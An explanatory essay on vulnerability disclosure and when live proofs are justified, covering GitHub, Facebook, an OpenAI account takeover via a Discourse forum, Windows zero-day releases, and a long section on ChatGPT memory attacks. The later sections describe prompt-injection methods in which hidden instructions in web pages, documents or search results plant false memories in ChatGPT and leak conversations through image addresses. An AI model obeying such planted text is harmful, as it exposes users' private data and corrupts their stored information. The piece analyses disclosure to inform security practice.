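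The Rails developers already knew how mass assignment worked, but Homakov had shown that even GitHub, with some of the most experienced Rails programmers anywhere, had failed to protect every form. This was evidence against Noria's argument that each site could look after itself. A Rails developer committed a change almost at once, and on 30 March spastorino (2012), in *[ANN] Rails 3.2.3 has been released!*, announced a safer default for newly generated applications. Existing sites kept their old settings, and now many more people knew how to attack them. When a blogger wrote about the affair on Posterous, another Rails site, comments with false dates soon appeared under the post, one from Homakov and two apparently from somebody else.

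Homakov had already demonstrated the weakness with the issue dated 3012, and he had changed only a record he created himself. But he posted it on the Rails project's list, and the Rails developers could not repair GitHub. If he had sent GitHub the same evidence and warned it to check its other forms, the company would probably have had enough to act on. The Rails developers would have been harder to persuade with this evidence, because they already accepted the facts but disagreed about the design.

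Two years later, a few days after GitHub launched a bug bounty, Homakov privately reported another attack, which combined five flaws. In *How I hacked GitHub again*, Homakov (2014) wrote that the first "alone isn't worth much" and that the second was useless without the first. Together, the five let an attacker read and change a user's private code if the user opened a crafted link. GitHub fixed the flaws before he published the details, and it paid him $4,000. If he had reported the flaws one at a time, a reviewer could reasonably have closed several as minor, but building the complete attack showed why they mattered.

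### Shreateh and the page nobody could see

In August 2013 Khalil Shreateh, an unemployed programmer from Hebron in the West Bank, found a way to post on any Facebook user's timeline, even if he wasn't their friend. He used it to post on the page of Sarah Goodin, a college friend of Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and sent the security team a link.

The link didn't work for the reviewer because only Goodin's friends could see her page, as Dice Insights' *Hacking Zuckerberg Gets Facebook's Attention* (2013) explains. The reviewer wrote, "I dont see anything when I click link except an error", in an exchange quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Defeats Facebook Privacy, Posts to Zuckerberg's Private Wall*. Shreateh replied that he could post on Zuckerberg's page too, but wouldn't, because he respected people's privacy. Facebook replied, "I am sorry this is not a bug," according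 to NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg's Facebook wall hacked by irate security researcher*. Shreateh wrote back that he now had no choice but to tell Zuckerberg, and posted his report on Zuckerberg's page with an apology for the intrusion.

Facebook disabled Shreateh's account, and within minutes a security engineer asked him how the exploit worked. Facebook fixed the flaw quickly, though the published dates conflict. Vice's *Facebook is refusing to pay a bug bounty* puts the post on a Sunday, whereas Latin Times puts the fix on the Thursday before. Both dates can't be right, because the post depended on the flaw. Facebook restored his account but refused to pay him a reward, which would have been at least $500.

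Matt Jones, a Facebook engineer, defended the refusal in a comment on the discussion site Hacker News, quoted in AFP's *No reward for hacking Zuckerberg Facebook page* (2013). He wrote that the team received hundreds of reports a day, many of them "nonsense or misguided". He considered it more important that Shreateh had used real people's accounts without their permission. Joe Sullivan, Facebook's chief security officer, admitted that the company had been "too hasty and dismissive" but upheld the decision. Sullivan wrote that Shreateh could have used a test account and sent more detail, such as the video he later published. Cluley's *Facebook admits mistakes, but still won't pay out* agreed with Facebook on this point but criticised its curt replies.

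Sullivan's criticism is fair, though it doesn't excuse the dismissal. A reviewer who can't open a link can ask for a recording before deciding there is no bug. But Shreateh already had a working exploit and needed to present it better, because he had put the evidence where Facebook's reviewer couldn't see it. Posting on Zuckerberg's page made Facebook see the evidence but didn't explain the flaw any better, so the engineer still had to ask about it. A list of the steps and a video of one test account posting on the page of another that wasn't its friend would have answered the reviewer's doubt without intruding on anyone. Facebook's rules already told researchers to work this way, according to Malwarebytes' *Zuckerberg's Facebook Hack Raises Questions of Security, Privacy*. Sullivan promised that future emails would explain what the team needed to confirm a bug.

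Donors then raised over $10,000 for Shreateh, iTnews reported in *Zuckerberg Facebook hacker gets $10k fundraiser bug bounty*. That was more than twenty times Facebook's minimum reward. Marc Maiffret of the security firm BeyondTrust, who led the collection, hoped it would remind other researchers that helping internet users came before their frustration with companies. But a frustrated researcher could also conclude that demonstrating a flaw on a famous person's page earns more than sending a second, clearer email.

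### Hacktron and the single code-change request

OpenAI's help forum runs on Discourse, forum software whose maker also hosts the site. People can sign in with their OpenAI accounts. Hacktron suspected that an attacker who controlled the forum might be able to use it to get into OpenAI's own services.

rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe two main flaws. Discourse passed certain uploaded pictures to a decoder that was missing a security repair, and a malicious picture could make the forum's server run the attacker's code. An error in OpenAI's sign-in system then let whoever controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT account of anyone who logged in there. Some of those people worked for OpenAI and had connected Codex, its coding agent, to the company's private code. The team used Anthropic's Claude models in the research, and went from first examining the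 picture uploads to reaching OpenAI's code in less than 72 hours.

On Saturday 25 July 2026, between 5:00 and 6:00 UTC, the team gained control of the forum. It sent OpenAI a report through Bugcrowd between 8:00 and 10:00. Between 13:30 and 15:30, it used an employee's Codex to open one harmless code-change request in OpenAI's main internal repository. It chose this demonstration to avoid learning anything sensitive. The team added the result to its report, messaged friends at OpenAI and stopped testing.

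At 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the first report, OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem. Hacktron had also reported the picture flaw to Discourse, which had a fix ready by Monday and published a warning to other forum owners on Tuesday. On 1 September OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. It said that its bounty explicitly excluded testing on the forum, and that the money was for the finding in OpenAI's own systems and not for "the actions against Discourse". Hacktron published its account on 13 September, well after both companies had made their fixes.

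| | Homakov at GitHub | Shreateh at Facebook | Hacktron at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's systems and accounts | The Rails project's account | Goodin's and Zuckerberg's pages | Discourse's server, several employees' accounts, OpenAI's code |
| What the tester changed | Added a key and a file | Added posts | Opened one code-change request |
| Private data read | None reported | None reported | Nothing sensitive, by the team's account |
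| From live proof to fix | 64 minutes | Quick, exact time unclear | 7 to 9 hours |
| Tester's account | Suspended, restored the same day | Disabled, then restored | No suspension reported |
| Reward | None reported | Refused, then over $10,000 from donors | $6,500 |
| Would test accounts have proved as much? | To GitHub, yes | Yes | The account takeover, yes; access to internal code, no |

Every developer moved fast after the live proof, but a private report might have worked too. GitHub says it promptly fixed the flaw that Homakov had reported two days earlier, and it also fixed the flaws he found in 2014 in good time. OpenAI had received the first report several hours before Hacktron entered an employee's account. The later proof or the messages to friends may have hurried the engineers, or they may already have been working on the fix.

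### What a minimal live proof requires

A minimal live proof is the smallest action on a system in use that settles the disagreement between the tester and the developer. It isn't needed when the tester can settle the matter on a private copy or with test accounts. Facebook doubted that the bug existed, and two test accounts would have resolved that. Hacktron could have signed in to the forum with its own OpenAI account and taken over that account. OpenAI would have known, without a demonstration, what its employees' accounts could reach.

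Hacktron's restraint inside the employee's account is therefore easier to defend than its decision to enter it. Nobody had dismissed the report, and OpenAI had only had a few hours on a Saturday to read it. In the team's favour, any attacker who found the same flaws could also have reached the code, and a reviewer who considered the forum out of scope might have left the report until Monday. A tester worried about this could first send the proof from the test account and message someone at the company, and enter an employee's account only if nobody responded.

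Where a live proof is needed, leaving a harmless mark is usually better than reading a file, because the developer can delete the mark afterwards. If a tester reads a secret, the company can't undo that or check how much the tester remembers. The mark's location also matters. Homakov first put a false date on his own issue, but later added a file directly to code that other programmers used. Hacktron only proposed a change and didn't alter the code itself. Even a proposal can have side effects, because many companies automatically run tests on each one, so its contents have to be harmless if executed.

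The tester also has to tell the developer immediately, because a demonstration and a break-in look much alike in a server's logs. GitHub called Homakov's action an "attack" and had to work out which accounts he had entered before it could judge his intentions. A list of every account, key and record he had touched would have saved GitHub some of that work. Hacktron filed a report before it entered the employee's account, then added what it had done there and stopped. Once the code-change request existed, opening a second one or looking through the employee's other connected services would have put OpenAI at more risk without making the finding more certain.

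Taking such care does not give a tester permission. Facebook withheld its reward from Shreateh although he had only posted messages, and computer-misuse law can apply to a tester who enters a system without authorisation, even if they do no damage. OpenAI paid Hacktron for the flaw in its sign-in system, but Discourse ran the forum server, and OpenAI's bounty had never covered attacks on it.

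## Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse, 2026: exploits published before a fix

Unlike GitHub or ChatGPT, Windows runs on the tester's own computer, so an exploit puts other people at risk only once the tester shares it. In April 2026 a researcher calling himself Nightmare Eclipse, and sometimes Chaotic Eclipse, began publishing Windows exploits, usually before Microsoft had a fix. In September he identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which Culp once managed. He had many grievances against Microsoft, but there is little evidence that the company had dismissed the flaws he published.

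### The releases, April to November

Most of the exploits allow privilege escalation, meaning someone who can already run programs on a computer as an ordinary user gains full control of it. An attacker needs some other way in first, such as a stolen password. Many of the exploits abuse Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows.

- 2 April: Naceri published BlueHammer, which attacks Defender. The code was buggy, but other researchers repaired it and got it working on fully updated machines, according to Help Net Security's *BlueHammer*.
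- 10 April: The security firm Huntress saw an intruder try BlueHammer on a customer's computer. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its April updates, on the 14th.
- 16 April: Huntress saw intruders using two newer exploits, RedSun, which gives full control, and UnDefend, which disrupts Defender. Neither flaw had a fix by 20 April.
- By 19 May: Naceri had added YellowKey, which gets around Windows' disk encryption, as well as GreenPlasma and MiniPlasma. Barracuda's *Nightmare-Eclipse* (2026) listed all three as unpatched. Naceri said that Microsoft had meanwhile fixed RedSun without announcing it.
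- 9 June: Microsoft fixed GreenPlasma and YellowKey. Within hours Naceri published RoguePlanet, another attack on Defender, as Daily Security Review's *RoguePlanet Zero-Day Gives Attackers SYSTEM on Patched Windows* (2026) recounts. By 12 June he had also released GreatXML, according to Ferreira (2026), in *Microsoft's bug-hunting nemesis extends vendetta with more zero-day attacks*.
- 9 July: Microsoft fixed RoguePlanet, having acknowledged it on 16 June.
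- 14 July: Naceri released LegacyHive about thirty minutes after Microsoft's monthly updates. It affected every supported version of Windows, according to Clubic's *Nightmare Eclipse récidive* (2026).
- 11 August: He released ShieldBreak, again on the day of the monthly updates.
- 29 August to 3 September: He published four exploits for other companies' products, made by CrowdStrike, NVIDIA, Avast and Kaspersky. Cyderes (2026), a security vendor, found that he had coordinated none of them.
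- 8 September: He released ShieldCrash.
- By 22 September: He had released a further Defender exploit, which Kovacs (2026), in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*, reported.
- 10 November: He released SignDrop, which gives local users full control of a Windows machine, according to Slashdot's *Windows 0-Day Dropped By Disgruntled Researcher Hands Hackers System Rights* (2026).

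That makes at least 17 exploits. Microsoft ships most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday, so if an exploit is released that afternoon, the flaw it uses may stay unpatched for four or five weeks. Microsoft can release a fix sooner, as it did for RoguePlanet, five days before the July updates.

Naceri's descriptions of his exploits were not always reliable. He presented ShieldBreak as a way around the RoguePlanet fix, but two outside experts, Will Dormann and Kevin Beaumont, said it worked differently, according to SecurityWeek's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'ShieldBreak'* (2026). Cyderes could not reproduce what he said ShieldCrash did, but still considered the underlying Defender behaviour a strong candidate for attack.

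### Had Microsoft dismissed the flaws?

On 27 May, Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) named the first six flaws and said their details "were not shared with Microsoft prior to release". But Simpson's *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) relays the researcher's claim that he had reported the flaws, with exploit code, before publishing. A case number or a dated email could settle this, but the reporting on the dispute relies on each side's word.

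BlueHammer is the exploit most likely to have begun as a private report. Help Net Security thought Naceri's post seemed to imply that he had told Microsoft first, but Windows Central judged this nearly impossible to confirm. Dormann, who had checked that the exploit worked, wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if MSRC had closed the case because the reporter refused to send a video. If that is what happened, Naceri could have responded by recording the exploit on his own computer and sending Microsoft the video.

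MiniPlasma involves a different complaint. According to a post on a forum run by Advania, an IT services company, it showed that a flaw with a CVE from 2020 still existed. If so, Microsoft had known about some version of the flaw for years without fully fixing it. That would be a good reason to send a new report with a short deadline, but it would not mean that Microsoft had dismissed the finding.

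Naceri also said that Microsoft had deleted the account he used to report earlier bugs and had not paid him for them, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Dispute with Security Researcher Escalates as Sides Trade Threats* (2026). Simpson argues that deleting a reporting account leaves a researcher with few good options, but Naceri still had some. Microsoft says it accepts reports from anyone, regardless of past dealings. He could also have gone to CERT/CC or to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, and which had credited him with discoveries since 2020.

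On this evidence, Microsoft may have dismissed a report of BlueHammer, but it probably learned of most of the other flaws when the public did. Nobody has suggested that CrowdStrike, NVIDIA, Avast or Kaspersky had dismissed a report from him.

### The firing and the court case

Naceri gave his own explanation in September, in a long thread that *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) summarises. In September 2024 he was working for MSRC in Germany when a vice president and a personnel manager called him to a meeting and told him he was losing his job for harming Microsoft's customers. A later email cited the company's security team's concern that he had shared information about a vulnerability with outsiders. By his account, Microsoft never told him who had received the information or when.

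He turned down a settlement offer that had risen from €20,000 to €55,000 plus a year's salary and help finding work, and now regrets it. Microsoft formally dismissed him in March 2025. He sued in the Cologne labour court, which upheld the dismissal. He says the case cost him more than $200,000 and that he had asked only to be allowed to stay in Germany. By mid-September 2026, Microsoft had not publicly responded to this account.

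Naceri said that "it was never about the bounties" and called the releases a protest against the way Microsoft had fired him and other employees. He had also complained about bounties in the spring. But his first post, on 26 March, which Swami's *The Nightmare Microsoft Created* quotes, already accused someone of breaking an agreement and leaving him "homeless with nothing", and that accusation fits a dispute over a job better than one over a bug report.

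So the firing seems to have been the main cause, with Microsoft's handling of his reports as a further grievance. The firing also explains why Naceri didn't stop when Microsoft fixed the flaws he had published. He published another on the same day that Microsoft fixed two of them. A patch couldn't restore his job or his right to stay in Germany, whereas a red-teamer who escalates over a dismissed finding has a reason to stop once the developer fixes it. The firing doesn't explain his attacks on the four other companies' products.

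### Microsoft's mention of criminal cases

In its May statement, Microsoft called it "never justifiable" to publish proof-of-concept code for unpatched flaws without coordination. It then said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers "and those that enable their criminal activity". Microsoft didn't name Naceri or say that publishing an exploit amounted to enabling a crime, but many researchers took the statement as a threat.

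Beaumont was "deeply uncomfortable" with using Microsoft's police contacts against people who publish flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash*. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems said that Naceri might have been unreasonable, but that the world's largest software vendor had to be "the adult in the room". Jericho (2026), in *MSRC; Tell The Whole Story Please*, accused MSRC of failing to appreciate its own history with disclosure. Microsoft had also disabled Naceri's accounts on its reporting portal and on GitHub, which it owns. Swami writes that GitLab, a GitHub competitor, removed Naceri's code too, but copies had already spread.

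On 1 June Microsoft said it had no intention of acting against people for doing or publishing security research, but would still work with the police when someone broke the law and maliciously caused real harm to customers. It admitted that "some interactions have fallen short", according to The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*. It also dropped the phrase "responsible disclosure", which it had officially retired in 2010 because it implied that anyone who chose another route was irresponsible.

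With its clarification, Microsoft ruled out the broadest reading of the threat, but it didn't say whether a researcher could be blamed for harm that criminals later did with a published exploit. It also didn't explain what a researcher should do if MSRC has received a report and declined to fix the flaw, the case where publication is easiest to defend.

The threat may have given Naceri more to publish. On 29 May he wrote that several researchers had contacted him and that some "just literally gave me free vulnerabilities", according to The Stack. Simpson also cites a US government survey in which 60% of researchers named legal threats as a reason they might not work with a vendor. Yet 92% had used some form of coordinated disclosure, and those who published instead had often done so after communication broke down. Threatening researchers who publish may therefore discourage some others from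 reporting privately.

### Exploitarium

On 27 June another pseudonymous researcher, known as bikini, published about 15 exploits for open-source software under the name Exploitarium. Within days the collection had grown to more than 30, covering the Linux kernel, the VLC media player, the 7-Zip compression program and other widely used projects. The researcher said that OpenAI's models and tools had automated the whole search, which fed programs unexpected data until something broke.

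bikini had warned none of the maintainers, and told Poireault (2026), in *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, that the release was meant to teach. bikini had reported flaws through the usual process before, but now thought working attacks on current software were "the best way for people to learn" and would attract them to the field. Practising on flaws that maintainers had already fixed would mean installing old versions, which bikini considered an obstacle for beginners.

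That obstacle is small compared with the risk to users. A teacher can wait for the fix, then publish a package of the old, flawed version that students can start with one command. The maintainers also hadn't dismissed bikini's findings, because bikini had never reported the flaws to them. Volunteers run many such projects, and they had to confirm and repair the flaws while attackers could read the same code. bikini invited strangers to request the CVEs.

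The worst flaw was in libssh2, a component that programs use to make secure connections. The flaw scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity and let an attacker run code without logging in. Ethan Andrews, a security analyst, told Poireault that attackers were already exploiting it. By 2 July the maintainers had written a fix but had not yet formally released it. Another researcher, Tristan Madani, had reported the same flaw through a proper channel, so the attackers may not have needed bikini's code. His report also weakens the case for long secrecy, because it shows that at least two people had found the flaw at around the same time.

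### What attackers did with the code

On 10 April, eight days after Naceri published BlueHammer and four days before Microsoft's fix, Huntress saw a program that it confirmed was a build of the code on his public GitHub page. This is unusually good evidence that criminals took an exploit from a public source. That is usually hard to prove, because they might have written something similar themselves.

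The damage seems to have been limited in that case. The intruder had probably entered through a compromised remote-access account, and none of the three published tools appears to have worked. The intruder also made mistakes that suggested little familiarity with UnDefend. Publication had given the code to someone who may not have been able to write it, but that person couldn't use it well either. Publication can also help defenders, who can study an exploit and learn to detect it. Defender recognised and blocked the copy of BlueHammer, and Andrews wrote 44 detection rules in response to Exploitarium. Such rules help only the organisations that install them, and an attacker can alter an exploit to avoid some of them.

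By mid-September, the US cybersecurity agency's list of flaws known to be under attack included those behind three of the ten Windows exploits that Burnel counts. That is a high share, since Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found that attackers had exploited only about one in twenty of the flaws published between 2009 and 2018. But Naceri's flaws were in the world's most common desktop system and got heavy press coverage, so they would probably have attracted more attackers than the average flaw even without the exploit code. The list also doesn't show how many victims the attacks had.

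An older study, *Before We Knew It* (2012), measured attacks before and after disclosure. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș of Symantec searched records from 11 million computers for files that exploited known flaws, and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Those early attacks lasted 312 days on average, so secrecy had not protected their targets. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose as much as 100,000-fold. Disclosure exposed far more people to attack, but it also let them defend themselves. The study can't separate the effect of published code from that of a description or a patch.

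Microsoft fixed BlueHammer 12 days after its release and RoguePlanet after 30. Both fixes were quick compared with a 90-day deadline, and publicity may well have sped them up. But if Naceri had reported the flaws privately with the same code, Microsoft might have fixed them nearly as fast, and the intruder Huntress found would not have had the code. Because he gave Microsoft no warning, his releases can't show whether private pressure would have failed.

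### Rebuilding an exploit from a description

Researchers who publish a description of a flaw but withhold the exploit code are relying on attackers needing time to write their own. AI shortens that time. In 2024 Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested an agent built on GPT-4, a model released the year before, against 15 flaws that were already public. The agent exploited 13 of them when given the CVE descriptions, but only one without them. It could search the web, so it may have found other people's exploits for some of the flaws, but the descriptions still accounted for most of the difference.

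Models have improved greatly since then and, as Project Zero noted, they can also start from a patch. A patch reveals more than a careful description because it shows exactly which code changed. Hints are less dangerous if they leave the agent with a large program to search, but bikini used AI to search large programs.

The invented daily risks from the earlier example (5% with a working exploit, 1% with only a description, 0.1% while the flaw is secret) also show how much the speed of rebuilding matters if a fix takes 30 days, as RoguePlanet's did.

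| What the researcher does | Chance of an attack before the fix |
|---|---|
| Publishes the code | 79% |
| Publishes a description, and attackers rebuild the exploit in 3 days | 76% |
| Publishes a description, and attackers rebuild the exploit in 14 days | 62% |
| Publishes a description, and nobody rebuilds the exploit | 26% |
| Tells only the developer | 3% |

If attackers need only three days, withholding the code lowers the risk by about three percentage points, while telling only the developer lowers it by 76 points. Even if the developer took 90 days to fix a privately reported flaw, the chance of an attack would be about 9%. The advantage of private reporting shrinks if attackers are likely to find the flaw on their own.

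Withholding code therefore protects users less than it used to, especially when the public description is precise. It is still worthwhile because some attackers lack the tools or patience to rebuild an exploit, and a two-week delay may give the developer enough time to release a fix. A researcher who has already shown the exploit to the developer also loses little by keeping it from everyone else.

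The same technology weakens one of the best arguments for publishing code. Schneier wanted demonstration code so that customers could check a vendor's denials. If an agent can rebuild the exploit from a private report, the vendor or an independent coordinator such as CERT/CC can check the claim within hours. Publishing the code adds less proof than it once did, though a vendor can still refuse to check.

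Publishing a detailed description before a fix has become harder to justify, because it may help attackers nearly as much as exploit code would. The strongest reason to publish one is that users can then protect themselves, for example by turning off a feature or blocking a connection. But the researcher can often name the product and the precaution without explaining how the attack works. If users can do nothing until the developer fixes the flaw, a description helps them only by pressuring the developer, and a private report with a fixed deadline can often do that at much lower risk.

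## ChatGPT's memory, 2024: a closed report reopened by a private demonstration

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, showed OpenAI his exploit privately before publishing it, unlike Naceri. In May 2024 OpenAI closed his report of a weakness in ChatGPT's memory. A month later he sent a complete attack that used the same weakness, and OpenAI fixed part of the problem before he published.

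### The image leak

When a chatbot's answer includes a picture from the web, the user's app requests the picture from the server that holds it. The request contains the picture's address, which can carry extra text. Suppose a hidden instruction in a web page gets ChatGPT to display a picture from an attacker's server, with the user's phone number at the end of the address. The app requests the picture, and the attacker finds the phone number in the server's records. The user doesn't have to click anything, and the picture can be invisible.

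Rehberger reported this leak in early April 2023. OpenAI had no bug bounty yet, so he emailed the company and found "little traction or appetite to fix the problem", as he recalled in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft fixed the same flaw in Bing Chat in May. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw* reported that OpenAI never answered him, but Rehberger mentions "lengthy discussions" with the company that April. He later demonstrated the leak publicly as new features gave ChatGPT access to more data.

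OpenAI released its first fix in December 2023, a day after Rehberger stole a consenting victim's conversation in a live demonstration. The fix made ChatGPT's website check each picture's address before loading it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* welcomed the change but warned that small amounts of data could still get out. Each app had to run the check itself. The iPhone app didn't, and in 2024 neither did the Mac and Android apps.

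### False memories

In February 2024 OpenAI introduced memory, which lets ChatGPT save facts about a user and recall them in later conversations. Someone who mentions a nut allergy in March can get nut-free recipes in June.

Rehberger tested whether outside content could write to this memory, using a Google Drive document, an uploaded image and a web page. The document and the image worked, but the web page worked only a few times. An attacker could plant dozens of false memories at once or delete every real one. If the memory of the allergy were deleted, the next recipe might contain nuts. ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice, and a user who noticed it could click to see the change.

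When Rehberger reported the problem in May, OpenAI, which separates safety issues from security issues, closed the ticket as a "Model Safety Issue". In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, he objected that the attack altered data stored in the user's account and affected every later conversation. This objection is strong, because a security team would want to know if a stranger could edit the notes on someone's phone by sending them a document. OpenAI might have replied that the memory tool worked as designed and that the model had merely used it too readily, but Rehberger never learned its reasoning.

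He published the finding that month, with videos, although OpenAI had not fixed it. Attackers could learn from the post, but users could protect themselves by checking their saved memories or turning the feature off. He did not publish how an attacker could combine false memories with the image leak.

### Combining the two weaknesses

The image leak normally ended with the conversation, because a new chat didn't include the malicious page. A false memory carried over to new chats, but it didn't send anything to the attacker.

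Rehberger planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to use the image leak in every reply. If a user asked the Mac app to summarise a malicious page on Monday and discussed a divorce on Thursday, the attacker would receive Thursday's conversation too. Deleting Monday's chat would not help, because ChatGPT stores memories separately.

Rehberger sent OpenAI a recorded demonstration of the whole attack in June. The original version of the attack stopped working in July, but he found a workaround. OpenAI closed the leak in September with version 1.2024.247 of the app. Rehberger presented the attack at the BSides Vancouver Island security conference on 20 September, about a week after the fix. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* gives the full timeline.

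This escalation put few people at risk. Only OpenAI received the complete attack before the fix, and Rehberger's account doesn't mention using any stranger's data. If OpenAI had ignored the demonstration, its users would have been no worse off. Publication still carried some risk for people who hadn't updated the app.

Keeping the combination secret gave users only limited protection, however, because Rehberger had already published both halves. A skilled attacker could have combined them that summer, but would still have had to think of doing so and make it work reliably.

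### Did the exploit change OpenAI's mind?

OpenAI acted on the June demonstration, but little suggests that it changed its view of the May report. The September fix stopped the Mac app from sending data out through pictures, but Rehberger pointed out when he published that websites and documents could still plant memories. His timeline lists the June demonstration as a separate report and has no record of OpenAI reconsidering the closed one.

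OpenAI had also accepted since December 2023 that the image leak needed fixing, so the June demonstration may have persuaded it to finish a repair it had already begun without convincing it that false memories were a security problem.

The June demonstration proved that the attack worked and showed a new impact. Proof helps when a developer doubts that a flaw exists, but Rehberger's May report already described working attacks, and OpenAI's recorded reason for closing it was that the flaw belonged in another category. OpenAI would probably have given the same answer to a clearer video of a false memory. The June attack showed private conversations leaving the user's account, a kind of harm that security teams readily treat as a security problem.

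The timing is some evidence that this new impact mattered. Rehberger had publicly warned about the gap in the phone apps in December 2023, yet OpenAI left the Mac app vulnerable until about three months after the demonstration. But OpenAI may instead have closed the leak because many more people were about to be exposed. It extended memory to free and paying users at the start of September, according to the security news site The Hacker News.

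Another researcher's experience in the same period shows that a working data leak was not always enough. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) described an attack that hid an instruction in a long text. If a user pasted the text into ChatGPT, the attacker could learn a chosen fact, such as the user's approximate age. Memory made the attack worse because the attacker could use one injection to make ChatGPT save the fact whenever it came up, and a second to collect it weeks later.

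OpenAI judged the report "non applicable". Schwartzman then tried MITRE, which said it couldn't issue a CVE for a web service that customers don't control. IPA, a Japanese government IT agency, said it couldn't act because of OpenAI's terms of use. Schwartzman published the attack, including its text, while it still worked.

Schwartzman's finding differed from Rehberger's in ways that may explain the different result. His attack leaked much less, and the attacker had to persuade someone to paste in the text. His proposed fix, which was for ChatGPT to temporarily stop opening addresses supplied by users, would also have removed a useful feature, whereas OpenAI could deal with Rehberger's attack by extending a check it already had. Schwartzman includes a video of the attack but doesn't say whether OpenAI received it. Even so, the case is evidence against the simple view that OpenAI dismissed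 descriptions and acted on exploits.

### New ways out, 2024 to 2025

Within weeks of the September fix, Rehberger found new ways to get data out of ChatGPT. OpenAI's address check allowed some websites where an attacker could collect what ChatGPT sent. He combined this weakness with a planted memory that made ChatGPT regularly fetch new instructions, so the attacker could keep controlling it remotely. He reported the attack in early October 2024 and recommended that ChatGPT ask users before saving a memory.

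This exploit was more powerful than the June one, but it didn't bring a quick fix. Rehberger presented it at Black Hat Europe that year and published it in January 2025 in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, along with the text that planted the memory. Later in 2025 he found that some of the weaknesses he had reported were still open and used one to show how an attacker could steal a user's chat history. He asked OpenAI for updates several times over a month and got none. He then published the attack, but this time withheld its exact text until a fix, as he explained in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. OpenAI added further protections around August.

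The security company Tenable was independently finding similar problems. On 10 December 2024 it reported its own way around the address check, described in its *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025). Twenty days later it reported an attack on memory through ChatGPT's search tool. ChatGPT passed web pages to a separate model that had no access to the user's memories, so a malicious page should not have been able to expose them. Tenable got the separate model to include instructions in its answer, and ChatGPT, which did have access to the memories, followed those instructions. An attacker could put the text that triggered this in a reader's comment under a legitimate news article.

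OpenAI's support staff repeatedly told Tenable to report the memory attack through Bugcrowd, although Tenable said it couldn't use the platform. An employee eventually confirmed that Tenable could report it by email. Tenable then asked for a status update six times, without a recorded answer, and published the flaw while it was still unpatched in *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*. OpenAI hadn't rejected the report, but months of silence can look much like a dismissal to a red-teamer.

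A report in April 2025 went better. Tenable found that a link could open ChatGPT and immediately submit the attacker's words, including a request to save a memory. OpenAI released a fix to everyone by 30 April, but Tenable found that the problem persisted, and OpenAI asked it for ideas. At the end of June, Tenable warned that it would publish in two weeks. OpenAI announced new protections on 11 July, three days before the planned date, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025). The deadline may have sped up the final fix, but OpenAI was already working on one.

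That November, Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) brought together seven flaws and techniques, including the planted memories. The researchers demonstrated a lasting memory leak on ChatGPT 4o and confirmed that several other attacks also worked on ChatGPT 5. OpenAI had fixed some of the flaws by then.

OpenAI had also started to restrict memory. ChatGPT could no longer use memory and a connected service such as Gmail in the same conversation, and instructions stored in memory couldn't make it open an attacker's links. These limits suggest that OpenAI now treated memory as part of its defences, whatever it thought of the 2024 ticket. Researchers at Radware, another security company, got around both limits and again achieved lasting data theft.

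Radware's report in September 2025 shows that stronger proof can help when the reviewer wants more detail. Bugcrowd asked for more information within two hours. Radware supplied it and then sent an improved attack that worked every time, which Bugcrowd reproduced a day later. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December. Radware's *ZombieAgent* also describes changing a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, an attack that could hurt someone without any data leaving the account.

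| Report to OpenAI | Effect shown | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rehberger, April 2023 | Data leaks from one conversation | Partial fix after 8 months |
| Rehberger, May 2024 | False memories | Closed as a safety issue |
| Schwartzman, 2024 | A chosen personal fact leaks | Deemed "non applicable" |
| Rehberger, June 2024 | All later conversations leak | Leak closed after about 3 months |
| Rehberger, October 2024 | Lasting remote control and data leaks | More protections after about 10 months |
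| Tenable, 30 December 2024 | Memories planted and stolen through search | No fix after 76 days |
| Tenable, April 2025 | One click submits the attacker's words | Fixed after 87 days |
| Radware, September 2025 | Lasting data leaks and altered memories | Fixed after 81 days |

A more complete exploit did not reliably get a faster fix. Rehberger's October attack did more than his June one, but the response took over three times as long. Some flaws were also harder to repair than others, and eight reports are too few to separate the effect of that difficulty from the effect of the proof's quality.

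### Memory in 2026

OpenAI has made it much harder to send data out through web addresses. Since January 2026, its published approach has been to let ChatGPT automatically load only addresses that a separate web crawler has already seen in public. The crawler has no access to conversations, so an address containing one user's phone number is unlikely to be on its list. For other addresses, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) acknowledges that this check doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy. Rehberger called the approach a significant improvement but not a complete solution, because small amounts of information could still leak.

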